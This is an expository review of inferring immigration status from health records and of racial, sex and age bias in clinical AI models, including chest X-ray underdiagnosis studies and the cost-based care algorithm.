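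*Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records using large language models* describes a fairly small language model trained to find 13 kinds of social information, such as housing and employment, in hospital notes from Nantes. The model found at least one kind for 95.8% of patients, compared with 2.8% for diagnosis codes. It worked well for subjects that doctors often write about, such as marital status and smoking, but was less reliable for subjects with few training examples or very varied wording, including income and education.

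Better reading cannot recover information that a record does not contain. Suppose that 450 of a clinic's 1,000 patients are migrants. The records of 180 of them contain a clear sign of it, while the records of the other 270 look just like those of the 550 non-migrants. A perfect reader would identify the 180 but could not distinguish between migrants and non-migrants among the remaining 820 patients, about a third of whom are migrants. To reach a sensitivity of 80%, it would have to find another 180 migrants by guessing. It would need to flag about 547 of the 820, and about 367 of those would be non-migrants. Its PPV would fall from 100% to about 50%. In real records, weak clues such as age and diagnoses shift the odds a little, but the same trade-off applies.

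Using different data can make these predictions more accurate. Fischer and colleagues predicted whether Kaiser patients were born in a country with a high rate of tuberculosis, which they defined as anywhere except the United States, Canada, northern and western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. They used logistic regression, and the only inputs were preferred language, recorded race or ethnicity, and the share of foreign-born residents in the patient's neighbourhood. The AUC was 0.85 on southern Californian patients held back for testing and 0.87 in northern California, where the model had not been trained.

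These scores are well above the Toronto model's, although the method is simpler. The Toronto model had no separate field for language or ethnicity, and Fischer and colleagues had about two million labelled patients. Their task may also have been easier, since it did not require distinguishing Canadians or Germans from Americans.

Language alone would have been a poor guide to country of birth. In the south, 84% of patients who preferred a language spoken mainly in high-tuberculosis countries were born in one, but this rule found only 37% of patients born in these countries, because many migrants are happy to speak English to their doctor. With a cut-off that flagged about a quarter of patients, the full model found 65% of them, with a PPV of 66%.

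The more accurate model relies heavily on race and ethnicity. Among patients in southern California with a known birthplace, 62% of Asian patients and 35% of Hispanic patients were born in a high-tuberculosis country, compared with 7% of White patients and 4% of Black patients. A model that uses these differences will tend to flag Asian and Hispanic Americans by mistake and overlook migrants from Russia or Nigeria.

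Wrong flags may be acceptable in tuberculosis screening, where they lead to a skin or blood test that the patient can refuse. Among patients who had been tested, screening those flagged by the model would have found one latent infection for every 7 to 9 people screened, compared with one in 17 under the health system's existing criteria. Using recorded birthplace would have found about one in 4. The same list of names would be much harder to justify if a wrong flag could lead to a visit from an immigration officer.

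### When few patients are migrants

Almost half of the patients in the Toronto study were born abroad, which is unusual even for a large city. The model's sensitivity and specificity might stay about the same at another clinic, but its PPV would depend on the share of that clinic's patients who were migrants.

In a clinic with 1,000 patients, of whom 50 (5%) are migrants, the model's sensitivity of 53.1% means it would correctly flag about 27 migrants. Its specificity of 83.2% means it would also wrongly flag 16.8% of the other 950 patients, or about 160 people. The positive predictive value (PPV) would therefore be 27 out of 187, or about 14%, and the model would miss about 23 of the 50 migrants.

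| Share of patients who are migrants | Correct flags per 1,000 patients | Wrong flags per 1,000 patients | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.6% (Toronto test group) | 242 | 91 | 73% |
| 20% | 106 | 134 | 44% |
| 5% | 27 | 160 | 14% |
| 1% | 5 | 166 | 3% |

The text rules' flags would be more reliable, but they would find very few migrants. In the clinic with 50 migrants, the rules would flag about four patients, two or three of them migrants. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two wrong flags in the Toronto test.

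Kaiser's results show a mild version of this effect in real data. About 24% of the southern patients with a known birthplace came from high-tuberculosis countries, compared with 19% in the north. At the same cut-off, the model's PPV was 66% in the south and 56% in the north. The north's lower share of migrants would by itself have reduced the PPV from 66% to about 58%.

The sensitivity and specificity could change too. A doctor in a town with few migrants might be more likely to note a foreign birthplace, which would help the model, or might use different words from a doctor in Toronto, which would hurt it. Garies and colleagues tested only one practice with one record system, so nobody knows which effect would be larger.

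Refugees are usually a much smaller group than migrants. The San Francisco clinic serves about 12,000 patients a year, and about 200 of them (less than 2%) use its programme for newly arrived refugees and asylees. If a model of refugee status were used there and made errors at the same rates as the Toronto model, only about one in twenty of its flags would be correct.

### Linkage to refugee data

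Linkage avoids this problem by using an existing label. Governments and resettlement agencies know whom they have admitted as refugees, and researchers can look for those people among a hospital's patients.

Refugees were fairly easy to identify in San Francisco because the city's health department runs health assessments for newly arrived refugees and people who have recently received asylum, and staff enter the results in both the clinic's records and a state database. Raphael and colleagues matched the two by medical record number. They identified 343 refugees and asylees, nine of them from an earlier assessment or a remark in the notes. They also drew random samples of 450 other immigrants and 202 US-born patients from the same clinic. The labels for those two groups are rougher because the researchers inferred them from the clinic's own records.

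Most datasets do not share an identifying number, so researchers have to match people on other details. Xu (2018), in *Common Diagnoses among Refugee Populations*, used the immigration data of Nebraska's Medicaid programme to identify people admitted as refugees, then searched for them by name, sex and date of birth in the records of the state's 87 non-military hospitals. The study used probabilistic linkage, in which a program scores how well two entries agree, and researchers accept pairs above a chosen score and check doubtful ones by hand. Deterministic linkage accepts only pairs that agree exactly on chosen fields. *Emergency care utilization by refugee children compared to controls* used both methods to find refugee children in Colorado hospital records.

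Xu found 1,803 refugees with outpatient visits, 1,047 with emergency visits and 558 with hospital stays between 2011 and 2015. Samples this large can reveal patterns that a single clinic would miss. For example, pregnancy complications accounted for nearly three times as large a share of hospital stays among refugee women as among other women, and refugee men had almost eight times the risk of an outpatient visit for tooth or jaw problems.

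About 10,000 refugees settled in Nebraska between 2002 and 2015. Many presumably stayed healthy or moved away, but the linkage must also have missed some. A name written in Arabic or Burmese script can have several English spellings, and a refugee who first settled in another state may never have entered Nebraska's Medicaid data. Xu counted every unlinked patient as a non-refugee, so any refugees the linkage missed became part of the comparison group. That group had more than a million people, so a few thousand misclassified refugees would barely change its averages.

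Some hospitals can use local knowledge instead of a database to identify refugees. *SARS-CoV-2 Prevalence in a Delivering Refugee Population* built on earlier work at a public hospital in Phoenix that had identified refugees by language, country of origin and connection with a local resettlement agency. The agency connection is the most useful of these, because language and country cannot distinguish a refugee from someone from the same country who came on a work visa.

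Linkage produces far fewer false labels than a model does if the matching is careful. But it finds only people on the list. An asylum seeker is usually missing from a list of accepted refugees, and so is anyone who never applied. The list also records status on arrival, so someone who came as a refugee in 2005 may have been a citizen for years.

Linking records by name also requires more trust. Garies and colleagues could work with records from which a program had removed names and telephone numbers, whereas Xu needed names and birthdays from both datasets. This produces a file that links named patients to an immigration category, which would be useful to anyone who wanted to use health data for enforcement. Researchers can reduce the danger by separating the names from the medical data after matching. Raphael and colleagues masked immigration status in all their datasets.

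### From birthplace to legal status

Correctly inferring a patient's birthplace reveals little about their legal status. Patients born abroad include naturalised citizens, permanent residents, students, refugees and undocumented people, and their medical records may look the same. Neither the Toronto questionnaire nor the Californian model distinguishes between these groups.

In *Using machine learning to impute legal status of immigrants*, Ruhnke, Wilson and Stimpson (2022) used a US government survey that asks immigrants whether they have permanent residence. They first applied a common rule that excludes everyone whose answers are incompatible with being undocumented, such as citizens and veterans, and treats everyone else as undocumented. Only about a third of the 4,924 people the rule classified as undocumented actually were.

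Machine learning improved on this only modestly. The best model had a reported PPV of 44%, even though it could use answers about family, education and work that medical records often lack. That figure is uncertain because the same table reports a sensitivity of 72%, a specificity of 62% and an accuracy of 86%. These cannot all be correct, since accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity and must lie between them. The "true" status was also partly inferred from people's answers about permanent residence. The count for the simple rule is easier to trust, but it is also discouraging.

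Heintzman, Marino and colleagues (2019), in *Using Electronic Health Record Data to Study Latino Immigrant Populations*, tried to identify Latino patients who were likely to be undocumented or to have arrived recently. Their algorithm combined routine demographic, financial and insurance fields in the records of Oregon community health centres, which treat many people on low incomes. They wanted to study these patients' health without having to ask them a question that might frighten them.

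The team had no official label to test the algorithm against, so they turned to staff who help patients apply for insurance and therefore routinely ask about immigration status. *Beyond Surveys*, a presentation of the study (Marino, 2019), reports that the team interviewed 12 of these staff, who looked at lists of patients they had worked with and gave the status of those they remembered. The algorithm agreed with the staff for 66.2% of 130 patients, and for 77.6% of the 49 patients about whom the staff felt moderately or very confident.

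This is weak evidence that the algorithm works. A coin toss would produce about 50% agreement on a yes-or-no question, and Marino describes the agreement beyond chance as moderate at best. The ranges of uncertainty, 57–74% for all patients and 63–88% for the confident answers, overlap so much that agreement may have been no higher for the confident answers. The staff remembered only about 30% of the patients on their lists, and people with a complicated immigration case may be easier to remember. The algorithm probably made some of the errors, since it could not recognise patients who lacked public insurance for reasons unrelated to immigration. The staff may have caused others by misremembering. Marino asked whether the algorithm or the standard needed more work.

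Later work in Los Angeles used much larger datasets but had no better way to check the labels. Axeen, Gorman and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Imputation Approaches for Immigration Status in ED Visits*, classified patients in about 1.1 million emergency visits as US-born, documented or undocumented, once with fixed rules and once with a statistical method. The two methods gave similar estimates of how often each group came in with a mental health or substance use problem and how often they were admitted. That agreement is reassuring about those two results, but both methods could share the same errors. Axeen and colleagues state that there is no verified way to identify immigration status in such records.

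Haro-Ramos and colleagues used the rule-based approach in their insurance study and describe it as validated. They acknowledge that it may misclassify patients, but expect few errors because few Latino immigrants hold temporary visas. When a study compares averages before and after a policy announcement, a moderate number of wrong labels mostly makes a change harder to detect, as long as the errors don't change when the policy does. That condition matters more than usual here because the labels depend partly on insurance and the outcome is how patients paid.

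*Can We Spin Straw Into Gold* used simulations to test whether five methods of inferring legal status could recover a known relationship between being undocumented and having health insurance. Rule-based methods gave biased estimates in every scenario. Statistical methods gave unbiased estimates only when they were trained on data that recorded both legal status and insurance for the same people, and hospitals rarely have such data.

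These methods can also become outdated. Axeen and colleagues warn against using a restricted form of Medicaid as the only sign that a patient is undocumented. As states open full Medicaid to undocumented residents, that sign will disappear from the records of people whose legal status has not changed.

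## How a recoverable trait biases a model's recommendations

A model trained on past medical decisions learns to predict what doctors did, whether or not they were right. If doctors treated Black patients less often than White patients with the same illness, the model can learn to do the same from anything in the record that correlates with race. Adam and colleagues cite research showing that Black patients with acute pain in US emergency departments were about 30% less likely than White patients to be prescribed painkillers.

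### A simulated treatment decision

Adam and colleagues combined real notes with simulated treatment decisions to find out how much of such a bias a model would reproduce. They took the redacted nursing notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from the Boston hospital and randomly assigned half of the patients an imaginary condition that called for treatment and was equally common in both groups. They then simulated doctors who treated eligible White patients more often than eligible Black patients. In the mildest version, the doctors treated 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients.

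A logistic regression learned to predict treatment from the words in the notes and whether the patient had the condition. It never received the patient's race. When the simulated doctors' treatment rates differed by 10 percentage points between races, the model was about 3 points less likely to recommend treatment for Black patients. When the rates differed by 30 points, the model's gap was nearly 10 points. These are averages over 100 runs.

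Since the researchers assigned the condition at random and told the model who had it, the notes contained no further information about who needed treatment. Any consistent gap had to come from words that correlate with race. The simulation shows that a model can reproduce a bias in this way, but it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a real hospital. Real notes describe how ill a patient is, which could leave race-related words with less influence. But a real doctor's bias may also depend on what nurses write. If doctors undertreat patients whom nurses call "demanding", a model can learn that directly from the word.

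### Why the model reproduces about a third of the gap

Adam and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks because models cannot predict race perfectly. A short calculation, which is not part of their study, illustrates how this works.

Suppose doctors treat eligible White patients at a rate of 0.8 and eligible Black patients at a rate of 0.5. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a patient with notes *x* is Black. If the notes matter only as a clue to race, the best prediction for an eligible patient is a weighted average of the two rates:

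predicted treatment rate = 0.8 × (1 − *p*(*x*)) + 0.5 × *p*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.3*p*(*x*).

The model does not have to calculate *p*(*x*) as a separate step. It only has to learn that certain words go with less treatment. Averaging the formula over each group gives

gap = 0.3 × (mean *p*(*x*) among Black patients − mean *p*(*x*) among White patients).

The table shows the results for equal numbers of Black and White patients.

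| How well the notes reveal race | Mean *p*(*x*), Black patients | Mean *p*(*x*), White patients | Predicted rate, Black patients | Predicted rate, White patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 points |
| Partly | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 10 points |
| Perfectly | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 30 points |

The middle row matches the simulation, and the same difference of one third would turn a 10-point bias into a gap of about 3 points. A difference in mean *p*(*x*) of about one third is also plausible for these notes, because it corresponds to an AUC of 0.83 if scores follow bell curves, as assumed earlier. The close match is partly luck, because the treatment model learned from only about 3,200 patients and had no race labels, so it probably picked up race less well than a classifier trained to do so.

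The gap could be much larger if a hospital turned the predictions into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose it treated only eligible patients with a predicted rate above 0.65, which means those with *p*(*x*) below 0.5. At an AUC of 0.83, about three quarters of White patients and one quarter of Black patients would qualify, a gap of about 50 percentage points, compared with 30 in the doctors' own decisions. If the cut-off were a predicted rate just below 0.5, every eligible patient would qualify and the gap would disappear. The cut-off can therefore affect the gap more than how well the notes reveal race.

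### When cost stands in for need

The simulated model learned from openly unfair decisions. A target that looks neutral can also put one group at a disadvantage, as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

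The algorithm's inputs included age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. It used these to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. At the hospital in the study, the system automatically identified patients with the highest 3% of scores for the programme. It prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

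Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

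The algorithm could predict cost accurately and still underestimate Black patients' need, because less money was spent on them than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. They had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

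The algorithm probably did not need to infer anyone's race to produce this bias. Past costs were among its inputs, so any patient who had struggled to get care, Black or White, would have received a low score, and Black patients were more likely to have struggled. Removing every clue to race from the other inputs might therefore have changed little.

The study's best-known result is that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. No algorithm could reach this ideal in practice, because the swaps relied on illnesses observed in the year being predicted. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, which give a better idea of what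 is achievable. All three excluded race and differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in its top 3% | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

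Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The illness model was worse at finding the most expensive patients, which matters if the programme's purpose is to save money.

Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random at each score level would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level would have given 26.9%.

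When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In October 2019, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which sold the algorithm, to show that the algorithm was not biased or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes their letter, in which they objected to the algorithm's reliance on "historic spending".

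### Whether a model uses what it encodes

Adam and colleagues knew where their model's bias came from because they had created that bias themselves. With a real diagnostic model, researchers may know only that a probe can predict race from the model's embeddings and that the model makes more errors for one group. The race information in the embeddings may not cause those errors.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested how much can be concluded from a successful probe. They trained probes to predict race from the embeddings of several networks, including two that had learned nothing about disease. The AUCs for identifying Black patients in Stanford's X-rays were as follows.

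| Network that produced the embeddings | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Not trained at all (random settings) | 0.67 |

One network was trained only on photographs, not X-rays, yet the probe worked as well on its embeddings as on those of the disease network. So a successful probe is not evidence that training on disease taught a network to recognise race, let alone that the network uses race to make diagnoses.

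A network can encode race without using it to diagnose disease. For example, an embedding might consist of two numbers, *a* and *b*, where *a* + *b* indicates disease and *a* − *b* indicates race. If the sum and difference are unrelated, a probe can read race perfectly from the difference while the diagnosis depends only on the sum.

Glocker and colleagues looked for this kind of separation by training a network to predict disease, sex and race together. It predicted disease about as accurately as before. The main patterns in its embeddings that distinguished racial groups were largely separate from those that distinguished sick patients from healthy ones. They found no strong evidence that the disease models used race. However, the models' scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) followed a different pattern in Black patients, and they warn that their methods could miss weak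 links.

A more direct test is to change how strongly a network encodes a trait and check whether its errors change too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. Shortcut learning means relying on a pattern that helps in the training data but is a poor basis for diagnosis. One example, from the shortcut-detection toolkit *ShortKit-ML*, is a visible chest drain, which can show that a doctor has already found and treated the problem.

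Brown and colleagues added a second output to a disease network so that it also predicted a trait such as age. During training, they could adjust this output's effect on the layers both tasks shared, pushing those layers to encode age more strongly or to discard it. They trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings, then measured how well each one encoded age and how much its error rates varied with age. If the networks that encode age more strongly also tend to be less fair, the test indicates a shortcut.

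For pleural effusion, the correlation between how strongly a network encoded age and how unfair it was came to 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.67 when the researchers selected training data in which patients with effusion were on average 11 years older than those without it, and was not significant when they balanced the ages. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on the balanced data and 47% in those trained on the skewed data, so the strength of the encoding alone was a poor indicator of fairness.

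The same test found a shortcut involving race. Among networks that detected enlarged hearts in Stanford's X-rays, the correlation between encoding race and unfairness was 0.47, and some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate. The test found no shortcut in a model for skin conditions, although the model encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Brown and colleagues conclude that this gap probably has another cause. The acne result is not clear-cut, though, because the correlation was 0.18, not far below the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion. The test also shows only whether a shortcut is present, not how much harm it does.

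In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for 24 patient characteristics, using about 231,000 X-rays from Boston. For each characteristic, they subtracted the part of the embeddings that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic. They then retrained a simple classifier to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia, and recorded how much its AUC fell. A large fall would mean the classifier had relied on the characteristic or on something closely tied to it.

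| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the embeddings | Average fall in AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to predict than race but mattered about twelve times as much, which makes sense because it causes changes visible on an X-ray. Removing race also barely affected the gap between the highest and lowest AUC among four racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070.

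This is good evidence that race did little to help these classifiers find disease, but it doesn't show that race had no effect on who would be diagnosed. If a model lowered every Black patient's score by the same amount, the AUC within each group would not change, but fewer Black patients would score above the cut-off. The removal was also incomplete because a more flexible classifier could still predict race from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.91. A hospital that adapted the whole network to its own data might therefore get a different result.

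Askari and Golnari measured errors at fixed cut-offs and got different results. They removed linearly readable information about age, sex and race together from the embeddings of Stanford's X-rays, then checked how often the models labelled sick patients as healthy. With one foundation model, this error was originally 16.7 percentage points more common in patients under 40 than in the largest age group, and the gap fell to 5.4 points after the removal. With another, it fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points in the first model, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure of any improvement, and the gap hardly changed in the second. Because the researchers removed all three traits at once, even a clear improvement for Black patients would not have shown that removing race was the reason.

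*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* makes a stronger claim, based on models for X-rays, eye images and skin images, that encoding demographic traits leads to unfair performance. The results for enlarged hearts support that claim, but those for acne suggest it doesn't hold for every task, so developers have to test each model and each diagnosis separately.

### Removing race from a model

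Leaving race out of a model's inputs sometimes reduces bias. In the illustration above, a model that received race would reproduce the doctors' full 30-point gap, while a model that had only the notes would reproduce about 10 points of it. Leaving race out can also remove a false adjustment. For years, American laboratories used a formula that estimated better kidney function for a Black patient than for a White patient with the same age, sex and blood result. If the adjustment is wrong for a particular patient, it makes failing kidneys look healthier than they are and can delay treatment.

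The main danger of removing race is that it hides a bias without ending it. The model in the simulation used notes that did not explicitly mention race, and the cost algorithm did not use race either, yet both disadvantaged Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the cost algorithm's bias only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race. Developers who leave race out of a model therefore still need data on patients' race to test the model for bias.

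Removing race can also discard useful medical information. Brown and colleagues note that melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin and keloid scars in people with darker skin. Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 10% of another group of the same size, and nothing else in the record distinguishes the patients. A model that ignores group membership would estimate everyone's risk at 15%. If doctors investigate only patients whose estimated risk is above 18%, they would investigate nobody, even in the group whose true risk is 20%. Glocker and colleagues cite research showing that a model sometimes needs information about group membership to be fair.

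Another option is to include race during training and then enter the same race for every patient when the model makes predictions. In the treatment example, a model given each patient's race can learn the rates of 0.8 and 0.5 directly, without using words as clues. If the developer then enters "White" for every eligible patient, the model predicts 0.8 for all of them. A model trained without race would predict an average of 0.7 for White patients and 0.6 for Black patients, so excluding race from training can preserve a bias that the developer could otherwise have removed. In practice, this method would remove the bias less completely, because a model may attribute part of the difference to words that correlate with race.

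Neutralising race is right only if the difference between groups is unjustified. In a melanoma model, it would erase a real difference in risk. The developer therefore has to know why race predicts the target, but often cannot tell from the data, because a group can have both a higher rate of disease and worse access to treatment. Measuring the cause itself, such as skin tone for melanoma, is usually better. When the target is the problem, as it was with the cost algorithm, the developer has to change the target, whether or not race is an input.

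## Measured differences in how well clinical AI works across groups

Researchers look for disparate performance by comparing a model's outputs with patients' diagnoses separately for each group. The most important differences are those that change a patient's care. Missed disease delays treatment, false alarms lead to needless scans and biopsies, and a miscalibrated risk score can put a patient on the wrong side of the threshold for treatment. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom a model labels as healthy.

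Overall accuracy can hide all of these problems. In the example below, a model is correct for 90% of the patients in each of two groups, yet it misses five times as many ill patients in group B as in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill patients | 100 | 100 |
| Ill patients called healthy | 10 | 50 |
| Healthy patients called ill | 90 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
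| Underdiagnosis rate | 10% | 50% |

### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

Much of the evidence comes from chest X-rays, because hospitals have published large collections of them. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on three such collections, from Boston, Stanford and the US National Institutes of Health, and on all three combined. The combined collection held 707,626 X-rays of 129,819 patients. The researchers then counted how often the networks labelled X-rays that showed disease as "no finding".

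In the Boston data, the networks underdiagnosed women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid more often than other patients. The rate was usually higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, were underdiagnosed more often than White women. Only the Boston data included race and insurance, so the results for those attributes come from a single hospital.

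The networks also underdiagnosed women and younger patients at Stanford, but in the NIH data underdiagnosis rates were highest for men and for patients over 80. This exception is hard to interpret because the NIH hospital admits only people with an illness that its researchers are studying, and the test set contained just 37 X-rays labelled "no finding" from patients over 80.

The groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. If the networks were simply worse at reading these groups' X-rays, they would be expected to make more of both errors. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the networks were selectively labeling these patients healthy. That describes the errors correctly, but the same pattern can appear when a disease is less common in one group, even if the model's risk scores are perfectly calibrated.

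Suppose that, at every age, 90% of patients whose X-rays show clear signs of disease are ill, as are 20% of those whose X-rays show faint signs. A model assigns patients exactly these risks and flags everyone above 50%.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signs (flagged) | 400 | 100 |
| Faint signs (not flagged) | 600 | 900 |
| Ill patients | 480 | 270 |
| Ill patients called healthy | 120 (25%) | 180 (67%) |
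| Healthy patients called ill | 40 of 520 (8%) | 10 of 730 (1%) |

The model misses a much larger share of ill younger patients because more of them have only faint signs. This probably explains part of the age gap in the real data, since far fewer of the patients under 20 were ill. The gap is still harmful because the missed patients go untreated.

In this example, a "no finding" result is equally reliable for both age groups, because 20% of the patients who receive one in each group are ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated this share for their networks and found a different pattern from the one for underdiagnosis. Women with a "no finding" result were less likely to be ill than men with the same result, and younger patients with that result were less likely to be ill than older ones. A hospital checking how many ill women a network misses will therefore get a different impression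 of it than a doctor deciding whether to trust a woman's negative result.

Setting a separate cut-off for each group could even out the underdiagnosis rates. But the researchers point out that the number of cut-offs multiplies with every trait considered, that small groups provide too little data to set a cut-off accurately, and that people don't always describe their own race consistently.

The study's labels are another weakness. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. If radiologists miss disease more often in some groups, the labels will contain the same bias, and the true gaps could be larger or smaller than the measured ones.

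### Comparison with radiologists

Some newer models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, so nobody has to label the training images, and they can look for a disease when given its name. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared one of these models, CheXzero, with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. The model's AUC was between 0.91 and 0.94 for three findings, including fluid around the lungs, and it was about as good as the radiologists or better. But the rate at which it missed disease differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' rate did.

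It is unclear how precisely the study measured those gaps. About 5% of the patients in the whole Stanford collection are Black. At the same share, about 36 of these 666 X-rays would be from Black patients, and only some of those would show any given disease. The smallest reported p-value, about 10⁻²⁰⁶, is lower than the researchers' test could produce from 666 X-rays. They probably ran the test on resampled copies of the data, which would make the result look much more certain than it is.

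A larger test used 39,053 X-rays from Alicante in Spain. Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that each appeared in more than 100 X-rays and that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. For 31 of these, the share of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women. For 45, it differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. One of the age gaps was 100 points, which suggests that one age group had very few cases. Radiologists had labelled the X-rays by hand, so errors by label-extracting software cannot explain these results, and chance is unlikely to explain all of so many large gaps.

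### Moving a model to another hospital

Developers can often reduce a performance gap between groups within the dataset they trained on. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* describes 3,456 networks trained on Boston X-rays, some with standard methods and others with methods meant to make them fairer. The rate at which the standard networks missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the fairness methods closed that gap with little loss of AUC.

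The researchers then tested the same networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks with a high AUC in Boston usually had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a trait, fairness in Boston correlated negatively with fairness elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was only weakly positive. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. This result depends on one pair of hospitals, because Stanford was the only other source that recorded race.

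*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the study, includes an example in the opposite direction. A network trained at Stanford underdiagnosed men and women there about equally. In Boston, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that a hospital relying on the developer's figures would not have known about.

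Networks with smaller differences in underdiagnosis between age groups also tended to have larger differences in calibration between those groups, with a correlation of −0.85. The earlier example shows why. Its risk scores were correct for both age groups, so a developer who kept one cut-off could equalise the underdiagnosis rates only by making some of those scores wrong.

AI models can also perform worse for all patients when used at a new hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity outside the hospitals that developed them, while sensitivity mostly stayed above 85%. The main problem in those studies was therefore more false alarms. A hospital has to measure both false alarms and missed cases in each group of its own patients.

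### Risk scores built on medical records

Group comparisons are less common for models that predict risk from medical records. *Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury in Oncology*, a 2026 review, describes fairness checks as uncommon in its field and warns that a good AUC does not show that predicted risks are accurate. The choice of outcome to predict also matters. The cost algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients but understated Black patients' needs.

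*A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions* measured the calibration of a risk score for cancer patients on a scale where 0 is perfect. The estimate was 0.005 for White patients and −0.064 for Black patients. The researchers considered the score largely calibrated across groups because every group's 95% confidence interval included 0. But the interval for Black patients ran from −0.134 to 0.011, so the study had too little data on them to rule out a serious error.

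Fairness checks can also miss a gap when diagnoses are incomplete. In *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery*, models that predicted heart injury around the time of an operation worked about equally well for men and women. Women made up 46% of the patients but only 42% of the recorded cases. They may have had these injuries less often, or doctors may have missed some. If doctors did miss some, a model could miss the same women and still appear to work equally well for both sexes.

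### When only the patient's description changes

Researchers can test a language model by keeping the medical facts of a case the same and changing only the description of who the patient is. If the model's advice changes without medical justification, this is strong evidence that it is using that description. The test does not show how often the model is wrong about real patients from the group described.

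Omar, Soffer and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 descriptions of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income. They were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as for other patients. Bias can therefore harm patients through too much care as well as too little, because unnecessary invasive procedures carry risks.

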